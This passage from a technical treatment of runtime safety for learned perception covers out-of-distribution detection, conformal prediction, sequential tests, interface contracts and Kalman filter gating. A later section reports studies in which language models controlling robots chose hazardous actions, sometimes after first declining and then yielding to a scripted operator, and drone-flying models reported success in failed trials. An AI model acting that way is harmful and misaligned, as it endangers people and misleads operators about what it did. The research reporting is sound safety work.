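The method relies on copies with equal test scores behaving differently on unfamiliar inputs, an effect that D'Amour and colleagues documented. It fails when the copies behave alike. If all five copies rely on a vessel's wake, they all miss the yacht at anchor and the spread of their predictions stays small. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that the spread can be small when the copies share an error. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture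 Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this problem in graph neural networks, which process data arranged as linked points. The copies converged to very similar predictions and continued to agree under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

Disagreement was more informative in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which tests models that predict how a scene with a movable block will change. In familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the predictions perfectly by error. It fell to 0.22 for predictions 15 steps ahead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Depending on how training constrains the copies, their disagreement either understates the true uncertainty or mostly reflects their random starting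 values, in which case a training parameter sets its scale.

These findings are consistent with ensembles being well calibrated. Averaging reduces the overconfidence of individual copies, which makes the combined confidence more accurate over many frames, even where the spread between copies is a poor warning for any one frame. Five copies also need about five times the computing, and the boat has a tenth of a second to process each frame.

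### Distance from the training features

A further method uses the network's features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary together. For a new frame with features $e(x)$, the boat then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

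$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

With one feature, this is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a frame with the value 16 has $D = 3$.

Training does little to make a classifier compute features that do not help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that does not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. They then measured how well the distance picked out pictures of dogs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

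Irrelevant features add further error, because they contribute to the distance without indicating that the input is unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that proved most informative in hindsight, AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images did worse on others, so the boat's developers could not pick a selection in advance that would work well for both diver's flags and burning ships.

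### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction does offer one, for any model, by turning its estimate into an interval that contains the right answer with a chosen frequency. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) describe the common "split" version in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. To apply it to the boat's range estimates, the developers set aside $n$ frames that the network has not trained on and measure the true range $Y_i$ in each. They then calculate the network's error on every frame:

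$$R_i = |Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)|$$

where $\hat\mu(X_i)$ is the network's estimate for frame $X_i$. Next they choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the errors. The interval for a new frame is

$$\hat C(X_{n+1}) = \hat\mu(X_{n+1}) \pm q, \qquad q = \text{the } \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest } R_i$$

With 99 frames and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that is 8 metres, an estimate of 60 metres becomes an interval from 52 to 68 metres. The guarantee is

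$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the 99 old frames and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new frame's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than $q$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, though a poor network gets wide intervals. Because the guarantee is an average over all frames, coverage could be 95% for yachts and far lower for rare kayaks.

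In fog, the new error will probably land near the top of the ranking, so the argument no longer holds. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two. At a distance of 0.15, a 90% interval covers at least 75% of cases, but at 0.9 the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. The bound is also hard to use because the distance is impractical to estimate without knowing both distributions.

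Barber and colleagues show the effect in records of Australian electricity use. Over a long stretch, the coverage of standard conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target. A version that gives recent cases more weight stayed near the target, but it needs a steady supply of recent cases with known answers.

The basic interval doesn't reveal the problem either, because $q$ is fixed in advance. The boat's interval is 16 metres wide in both fog and sunshine. Designers can instead calibrate for the worst conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Calibrating this way restored coverage on every mixture, including those where the standard method had failed, but coverage was far above the target. On a clear day, an interval wide enough for fog might extend inside the boat's 100-metre limit when the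 ship is actually 150 metres away.

### The cost of false alarms

At ten frames a second, a model processes 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames therefore raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. The threshold common in research, which accepts 95% of ordinary frames, would raise 1,800 an hour. A boat that went into neutral at each alarm would hardly be usable, and a remote operator who got that many alarms would soon ignore them.

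A stricter threshold that wrongly flags one frame in a million would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but it would also miss more unfamiliar frames. Requiring three flagged frames in a row helps only if the false alarms are scattered, and all 36 might come from 3.6 seconds of spray on the lens.

### Accumulating evidence over time

Sequential tests keep a running total, so many slightly strange frames can add up to an alarm. They usually first convert each frame's strangeness into a p-value, the share of calibration frames that are at least as strange. If 2 of 100 calibration frames are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value is 0.02. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in familiar conditions but cluster near 0 in unfamiliar ones.

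A martingale test treats this as gambling, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains. An imaginary player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on small p-values. One simple bet multiplies the capital by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ at each frame, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.8 multiplies it by 0.56. If p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages exactly 1 and the player cannot expect to profit. A large capital is therefore evidence of change. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in unchanged conditions is at most $\alpha$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that an alarm threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Three successive p-values of 0.01 would raise the starting capital to 125 and trigger the alarm within 0.3 seconds.

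The same test can be very slow after a long quiet period. The factor averages 1 only because of rare large wins, and the capital shrinks in a typical run of ordinary frames. An hour of such frames would reduce it to about $e^{-6950}$. Even if every frame after that had a p-value of 0.01, the capital would take about seven minutes to reach 100.

Practical tests bet more cautiously, but they also take longer to detect a change after a long quiet period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, fed 8,000 clean images to a monitor and then switched to heavily corrupted ones. An earlier martingale method took a median of 245 images to detect the change, and their own took 51. At the boat's frame rate and a speed of 5 metres a second, the boat would travel about 123 and 26 metres during those delays. Their method divides the starting capital among many players,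 one starting at each frame, so there is always a player who starts just after the change with a full stake. They also proved that for any test that limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet period.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, gives up that lifetime limit. It keeps a total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_{t-1} - \delta)$$

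and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $\tau$. Here $m$ is the latest evidence of strangeness and $\delta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Because the total cannot fall below zero, quiet hours build up no debt. In exchange, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and the designer can control only the average time until it does.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies both kinds of test to a simulated emergency braking system. A learned component estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images at 20 frames a second. Its training data included only light rain. In one run with heavier rain, its error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

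Their first detector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the strangeness score. The second detector measured how far an image's learned representation was from the centre of the training data. Successive frames are too alike for the martingale guarantee to hold, and a plain martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions. The first detector therefore drew several reconstructions of each frame and fed the evidence from them into a CUSUM. The second used a short sliding window.

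In 200 runs, both detectors caught all 92 cases of heavier rain. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, depending on the settings, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres in that time. The 108 runs without heavy rain produced zero to two false alarms. If each run lasted about 7 seconds, like one that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Two false alarms in 13 minutes is more than nine an hour, and even zero would be too little evidence that the rate is low enough for a boat that runs all day.

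### Whether an unusual input means a coming failure

All these methods try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but a model may handle such inputs well. Dario and colleagues' runway network, for example, made errors almost as rarely outside its approach cone as inside it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) instead defined the ideal monitor as one that flags exactly the inputs on which a particular model is wrong. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should predict safety violations directly, because even a wrong output may do no harm to the system as a whole.

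Their main illustration is the cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained a small neural network to do this, then changed the gravity, the length of the pole or its mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 time steps for each setting. They counted the system as safe while the pole's angle $\theta$ stayed under 12 degrees and the cart's position $x$ stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin over the next 20 steps was

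$$\rho = \min_{t}\;\min\bigl(12-|\theta_t|,\; 2.4-|x_t|\bigr)$$

If the pole tilts by at most 7 degrees and the cart moves at most 1 unit, the margin is 1.4. A negative margin means a violation.

Lin and colleagues also calculated the likelihood of each movement under the training conditions. For many settings this likelihood dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high, so a novelty alarm would have sounded in many safe runs. The controller handled changes in mass well but did worse in stronger gravity and with some pole lengths.

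Trials on robot arms also support the argument. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five novelty detectors on a real robot running π0.5. Their balanced accuracy at predicting failures was between 0.54 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that such detectors tend to flag runs as failures too early.

The alternative that Lin and colleagues propose has a learned predictor forecast the vehicle's next five positions and compute the safety margin from them. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. To set the allowance, they use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its own miss rate as it goes:

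$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $e_t$ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\delta_t$ adjusts. They used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which enlarges the next allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out at one miss in ten for any sequence of data, so the guarantee does not need exchangeability.

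However, this guarantee applies to long-run averages. Starting from $\delta_1 = 0.1$, under the formula, 23 misses can occur in a row before the allowance becomes unlimited. At ten steps a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, during which the boat travels more than 11 metres.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation on a small car that used a laser rangefinder to steer through corridors, and on a racing car driving among other vehicles. Recall is the share of upcoming collisions that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were justified.

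| Monitor | Recall, 5 laser beams missing | Precision, 5 laser beams missing | Recall, 5 other cars | Precision, 5 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| With adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| With allowance and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The full monitor missed few collisions, but about two in five of its alarms among the other cars were false. So monitoring safety directly does not remove the false-alarm problem.

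### The case for novelty detection

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles, so that they can treat safety monitoring separately from perception. On the example boat, though, this knowledge comes from the detector. If the detector misses the diver's flag, a monitor that relies on its output will calculate a comfortable margin because no obstacle was reported. A novelty detector works on the image, where the flag is still visible, so it may react.

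The predictor inside a safety monitor is also learned, and it too gets worse under shift. The average error of Lin and colleagues' predictor rose from 0.052 to 0.103 when five laser beams were missing. Retraining partly corrected this and raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94. But the system first had to collect examples from the new conditions, including crashes, and a boat encountering a diver's flag for the first time has no such examples.

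Adaptive methods also need prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. A vehicle can get this for its own position by comparing the forecast with where it is half a second later. But if the boat misses a diver's flag, it may not detect the mistake until it runs over the flag. Liu and colleagues note that correct answers often arrive late or never, whereas a monitor can check inputs immediately.

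Published scores for direct failure monitors may be too high as well. Failed robot runs often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can score well by measuring elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a study in which a simple counter had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, and controlling for early exposure cut another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637.

The two approaches can work well together, despite the dispute over them. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the camera images are unfamiliar and the robot policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures and raised fewer false alarms on unfamiliar scenes that the robot handled well. A variant that needs only one of the two conditions warns earlier and catches more failures, but it also raises more false alarms. The study recommends this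 variant where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

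## What control code assumes about the values it receives

A warning that a frame looks unfamiliar helps only if the control code acts on it. The example boat's stopping rule (three consecutive frames scoring at least 0.8, with a range under 100 metres) depends on unstated assumptions, such as that the range is in metres and that the three scores come from three different pictures. The assumptions that control code makes about its inputs, written down or not, form its interface contract. Software tools automatically check little of this contract, often only that each value is a number.

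### Units and range

Suppose a new detector outputs the range in feet, but the control code assumes metres. The code then treats an obstacle 76 metres away as if it were 250 metres away, and the boat keeps going until the obstacle is about 30 metres away. The reference point can also cause errors. If the range is measured from a camera 4 metres behind the bow, it is always 4 metres longer than the distance from the bow to the obstacle.

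Code also assumes that values stay within the limits it can handle. A well-known failure of this assumption destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The rocket had no learned components, and *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traces the loss to fixed code.

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial units, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and included a routine for aligning the unit before launch. Because of an Ariane 4 requirement, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it no longer served any purpose. It calculated horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal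 speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large for the integer even though the sensors were working.

The conversion raised an error, and the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. The standby unit could not take over, because it ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason up to 72 milliseconds earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

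Engineers had looked for this kind of error beforehand and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for horizontal bias, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full flight simulations used software substitutes for the real units. The Board concluded that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits.

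A range check would have caught the Ariane value, and would catch a rudder command of 400 degrees from a saturated network. It would not catch sun glitter reported at a distance of 60 metres, because 60 metres is an ordinary value.

### Rate of change, freshness and validity

Some errors show up only when the code compares a value with the previous one. If the boat's range output jumps from 60 to 95 metres between two frames, the obstacle would have to be receding at 350 metres a second. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) applies this idea to the speeds of nearby road users. The smallest sudden error that its check can detect is

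$$dv_{\min} = \min(a_{\text{acc}},\,-a_{\text{br}})\,\delta t + \sqrt{2}\,\Delta\tilde v$$

where $a_{\text{acc}}$ and $a_{\text{br}}$ are the limits on acceleration and braking, $\delta t$ is the time between measurements and $\Delta\tilde v$ allows for measurement error. With limits of 3 metres per second squared, measurements every 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 0.2 metres a second, the check detects jumps of about 0.6 metres a second. An error that builds up in smaller steps gets through.

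Control code also assumes that its inputs are current. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual software and hardware for neural networks are designed for good average speed, with little regard for the worst case. Outputs therefore arrive with highly variable delays, which can make a control system unstable. If the boat's detector is half a second late, the range it reports is 2.5 metres too long.

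The problem is worse if the detector hangs and its last output stays in memory. A score of 0.85 from a single frame then satisfies the three-frame rule, because the code reads the same value three times. If the last score was 0.1, the code keeps treating the water as clear. A timestamp or frame number on each output would reveal both problems if the code checks it. The drone-control server that Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* makes this kind of check. When its data from the aircraft are stale, it refuses commands that would start a movement but still accepts commands to land or return.

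The control code can also misread what the detector sends when it has no range. It would treat a zero as an imminent collision and 9,999 as open water. Many programs use a special value called NaN, "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, the test "NaN is less than 100" is false, so the boat would keep its throttle open. A separate validity flag avoids the ambiguity. The main computer on Ariane 5 had no such protection against the diagnostic pattern.

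### Independence of successive errors

The boat's three-frame requirement is a persistence rule, under which the control code acts on a detection only if it lasts. The rule is meant to filter out brief false detections, but like Pai's rule for airport signs, it depends on errors being independent.

Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent obstacle in 10% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given frames are all wrong is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they are fully correlated, as with a patch of glitter that stays in view, the second and third frames are wrong whenever the first is, and the chance remains 10%. For cases in between, a simple model gives

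$$\Pr(\text{three wrong in a row}) = p\,r^2$$

where $p$ is the error rate per frame and $r$ is the chance that another error follows an error. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the result is 2.5%. Even 0.1% is not very good at ten frames a second, since independent errors at this rate would still stop the boat about once every two minutes.

Persistence rules also delay or suppress correct detections. When a boat approaches a ferry in low sun, waves might tilt the camera so that the score alternates between 0.9 and 0.7. Every second frame would then reset the counter, which would never get past one, so the boat would never stop, even though the score averages 0.8. Pai's rule, which requires 6 detections in 12 images, would just barely confirm the ferry. A latch, a software flag that stays set after its trigger has gone, would also preserve the detection. Both let more false detections through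 than the original rule.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how errors in single frames add up to a crash. In their example, a car drives at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, and a neural network checks laser scans for vehicles ten times a second. The tracker drops a vehicle after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, a further five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable, so a collision takes at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limits for an image-based detector.

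In uncrowded scenes the network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, and Salay and colleagues raised this figure to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of missing the car in 14 or more frames of a 55-frame approach is about 1 in 87,000. They acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the network may miss in every frame. In the extreme case where all the misses came from such cars, about one approach in 15 would be at risk, nearly 6,000 times as many as with independent misses. The risk therefore depends on the cause of the errors as well as their frequency. For example, Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by a car's reflective paint keep recurring.

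Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested this in simulation with Apollo, an open-source driving system (*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They made the vehicle ahead disappear from Apollo's inputs for random intervals, and varied the share of time it was missing and the average length of the gaps. The length of the gaps mattered much more than the share of time the vehicle was missing.

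One way to deal with such errors is to include them in what the control code assumes about its inputs. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the perception errors statistically and derives a condition under which the vehicle's control remains stable despite them. The guarantee then depends on the real errors following the model, which they are least likely to do in conditions unlike the test data.

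### What a single number leaves out

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) writes the chain from world to command as two functions. A perception module $h$ turns the vehicle's state $x$ and environment $e$ into an observation, and a controller $g$ turns the observation into a command:

$$u = g\bigl(h(x, e)\bigr)$$

If two situations produce the same observation, they must produce the same command, however different they are.

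Suppose a shape in the mist is equally likely to be a dinghy 40 metres away or a ship 200 metres away. A network trained on squared error tends to output the average, 120 metres, although there is nothing at that distance. Since 120 metres is above the code's 100-metre threshold, the boat keeps going, with a 50% chance that a dinghy is 40 metres ahead. If the detector output both possible distances, the code could act on the nearer one.

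Labels lose information in the same way. A detector might assign probabilities of 40% to glitter, 30% to a buoy and 30% to a swimmer. Code that receives only the most likely label, "glitter", carries on despite a 60% chance of hitting something solid.

A confidence score preserves some of the doubt, but the code still has to interpret it. If the score were a true probability $p$, the boat should stop whenever the expected cost of continuing exceeded the expected cost of a needless stop:

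$$p\,C_{\text{hit}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$$

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the boat should stop at any collision probability above about 1%. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if a needless stop is four times as bad as a collision, which nobody believes. Developers choose figures like 0.8 by adjusting the threshold on a particular detector until the number of false alarms is tolerable, so the threshold is a setting for that detector.

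### A new model under unchanged code

Replacing a model can therefore break code that nobody has changed. Suppose the developers correct the boat detector's overconfidence by temperature scaling, with a constant of 2. The output format and the ranking of frames stay the same, and the detector's confidence is more accurate. But a frame that used to score 0.9 now scores 0.75, which is below the threshold. The boat now ignores every frame that used to score between 0.80 and 0.94.

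A replacement can violate other parts of the contract. A larger network may be more accurate but slower, so its outputs arrive later. Another may make fewer errors but in longer runs, which undermines the three-frame rule. D'Amour and colleagues found that even retraining the same network with a new random seed can change its behaviour outside nominal conditions. Waymo's recall of its driverless taxis over school buses is a real case of a model changing while the rules stayed the same.

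Salay and colleagues recommend rechecking the bounds on each type of error whenever the model changes. The rest of the safety argument, including the test sets, can usually stay as it is. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the rocket was new and the inertial software stayed the same. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that engineers were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

### Language models that issue commands

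In some newer systems, a language model chooses the command. The fixed code receives structured text that names an action and its parameters, such as an instruction to pour bottle 2 into beaker 1. A format check can confirm that the action and both objects exist and that any numbers are within limits, but it does not check whether bottle 2 contains water or bleach.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured how often valid plans are dangerous. In one task, a robot must put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving it on the table and shutting it in a drawer both complete the task, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. A program checked each plan for dangers that the models had to infer from the description. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, the best planner of the 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed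 to produce a valid plan 0.4% of the time and produced a dangerous one about 28% of the time.

Among 18 open models, the rate of producing valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and was far higher for larger models, but the rate of avoiding danger stayed between 38% and 57%. As models improve in this way, a format check has fewer errors to catch, while most dangerous plans still pass it.

More recent models show the problem too, though unevenly. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as putting samples in a reagent fridge when one of the samples was a *Salmonella* culture. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when Alt described the scene in a chat and asked what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm through ordinary calls such as "pick" and "place". These figures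 include cases where a model first declined and then gave in to a scripted operator.

The increase came entirely from the three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% without a trend. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model's output included a warning about the hazard before the model acted, but code that reads only the command would not have used that warning.

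*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar gap for openly unsafe tasks, in tests that included a real two-armed robot. The command format is one suspected cause. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models on harmful instructions, notes that models tend to refuse less reliably when they have to answer in a structured format. Alt's results are compatible with this but do not establish it. Unsafe actions rose by 8 percentage points when the models had to answer in robot calls, but with only eleven tasks the rise could be due to chance, and the input also changed at that step.

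A language model, in turn, relies on the messages that the control code sends back. Ramos Silva and Burke had language models fly simulated and real drones in 1,037 scored trials. The models reported success in 62 of the 124 trials that failed. The server's most common misleading message was "success", which meant that the server had accepted a movement command. The models treated it as confirmation that the drone had arrived, and some sent the next command while the drone was still on its way.

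Timing also depended on the model. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, the drones came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 simulated trials, and the times ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model could let time pass only by making another call, and a typical call took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds depending on the model. Swapping models therefore changed the length of the hover, even with the same prompt and server. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that timing belongs in fixed code. A script without a language model flew the routine missions with exact timing, though it could not have handled a task nobody had written out in advance.

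Catching a well-formed but wrong command requires checking what it would do. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a gate that analyses each instruction before execution, then approves it, rejects it or asks a human for clarification. NASA's engineers went further in December 2025, when the language model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars and wrote the commands in the rover's own command language. According to NASA, the team ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The engineers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, adjusted it at a narrow passage where ground-level images that Claude had not had showed sand ripples more clearly. The two drives covered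 210 and 246 metres. This kind of review takes too long for a boat 20 seconds from an obstacle.

### Identical prompts, different outputs

Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

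In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

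The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, whereas $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the usual software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can change with the number of other people using the service. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

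He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially when it reasons at length before answering.

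For a robot, a changed token could turn "right" into "left", and both would pass a format check. One successful test of a prompt therefore does not show that the next run will produce the same command. Removing the variation makes tests repeatable, but a wrong command then recurs every time. When Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 simulated drone flights that had passed, three failed, though the variation may have had other causes.

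## Learned measurements in navigation and collision avoidance

The example boat's stopping rule can compare a range only with earlier ranges, but navigation code can compare each measurement with a prediction of what it should be. Most vehicles do this in their state estimator, usually a Kalman filter. The estimator's interface contract also requires every measurement to come with a variance, the square of its typical error. When a neural network supplies the measurement, the variance comes either from the network itself or from its errors on test data. In off-nominal conditions, either variance can be far too small.

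### The Kalman filter and its gate

Suppose the boat has lost its satellite signal, and once a second a network estimates its position along a channel from a picture of the shore. Before each reading, the filter predicts the position from the last estimate and the boat's speed. Call the prediction $\hat x^-$ and its variance $P^-$, and call the network's reading $z$ and its stated variance $R$. The filter computes

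$$\nu = z - \hat x^-, \qquad S = P^- + R, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{S}$$

The innovation $\nu$ is the gap between reading and prediction. $S$ is the variance that this gap should have if both stated variances are right. The gain $K$ is the fraction of the gap by which the estimate moves:

$$\hat x^+ = \hat x^- + K\nu, \qquad P^+ = (1-K)\,P^-$$

Between readings the variance grows again, because current and wind push the boat around. A filter that tracks several quantities uses the same formulas with matrices, and $S$ becomes $HP^-H^\top + R$, where $H$ converts the estimated state into the expected measurement.

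The filter can also refuse a reading. An innovation gate accepts it only if

$$\frac{\nu^2}{S} \le 6.63$$

If both errors follow normal distributions with the stated variances, 99% of readings pass. For a reading of three numbers, the statistic is $\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$ and the 99% limit is 11.34. The NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) explains that a purely linear filter would not need a gate. However, most vehicles use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships with straight lines, and large innovations take it outside the range where those approximations hold.

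If the predicted variance is 1 m² and the network outputs a variance of 0.25 m², $S$ is 1.25 m². A reading 5 m from the prediction scores $25/1.25 = 20$, and the gate rejects it. A reading 2 m away scores 3.2 and passes. The gain is 0.8, so the estimate moves 1.6 m towards the reading. The filter then reports a variance of 0.2 m², or a standard deviation of 0.45 m.

If the prediction was right and the network was wrong, the estimate is off by more than three times its reported standard deviation. The filter would have reported the same 0.45 m after a perfect reading, because the formula for $P^+$ does not contain the reading. Some safety filters widen their margins as the reported uncertainty grows, but the only uncertainty they would receive here is the 0.45 m.

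A realistic variance would have limited the damage. If the developers had known that the network is typically 2 m off in such light, they could have stated a variance of 4 m². The same reading would then have moved the estimate by 0.4 m, and the reported standard deviation would have been 0.89 m. The gate would also have been wide enough to pass a reading 5 m off, but that reading would have moved the estimate by only 1 m.

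### Errors that pass the gate

Because the gate compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings, an error that grows slowly can shift the prediction too. Suppose the network's error grows by 0.5 m every second, perhaps because the falling tide makes the shore look less and less like the training pictures. If the predicted variance is back at 1 m² before each reading, the innovation settles at $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ m, ignoring random noise. An innovation of that size scores 0.31, far below the limit of 6.63. After a minute the estimate is 30 m off, but the filter's reported standard deviation is still 0.45 m and the gate has rejected nothing. In this filter, any steady drift of up to 2.3 m a second would pass.

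One remedy is to add up the scores over a window of recent readings and compare the total with a limit for that many readings. *Fault Detection*, a set of US Air Force Academy course notes (USAFA ECE), recommends this for slow faults. With the boat's drift, the total would on average reach its 95% limit after about 60 readings, when the estimate is already 30 m off. Longer windows catch slower drifts, but *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors* (Quartararo and Langel, 2022) shows that they are also more sensitive to errors in the assumed variances, which can move false-alarm and detection rates far from their designed values. Quartararo and Langel therefore run several monitors with windows of different lengths. Sensitivity to variance errors is a serious drawback for a learned sensor, since its stated variance is often the least reliable number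 in the filter.

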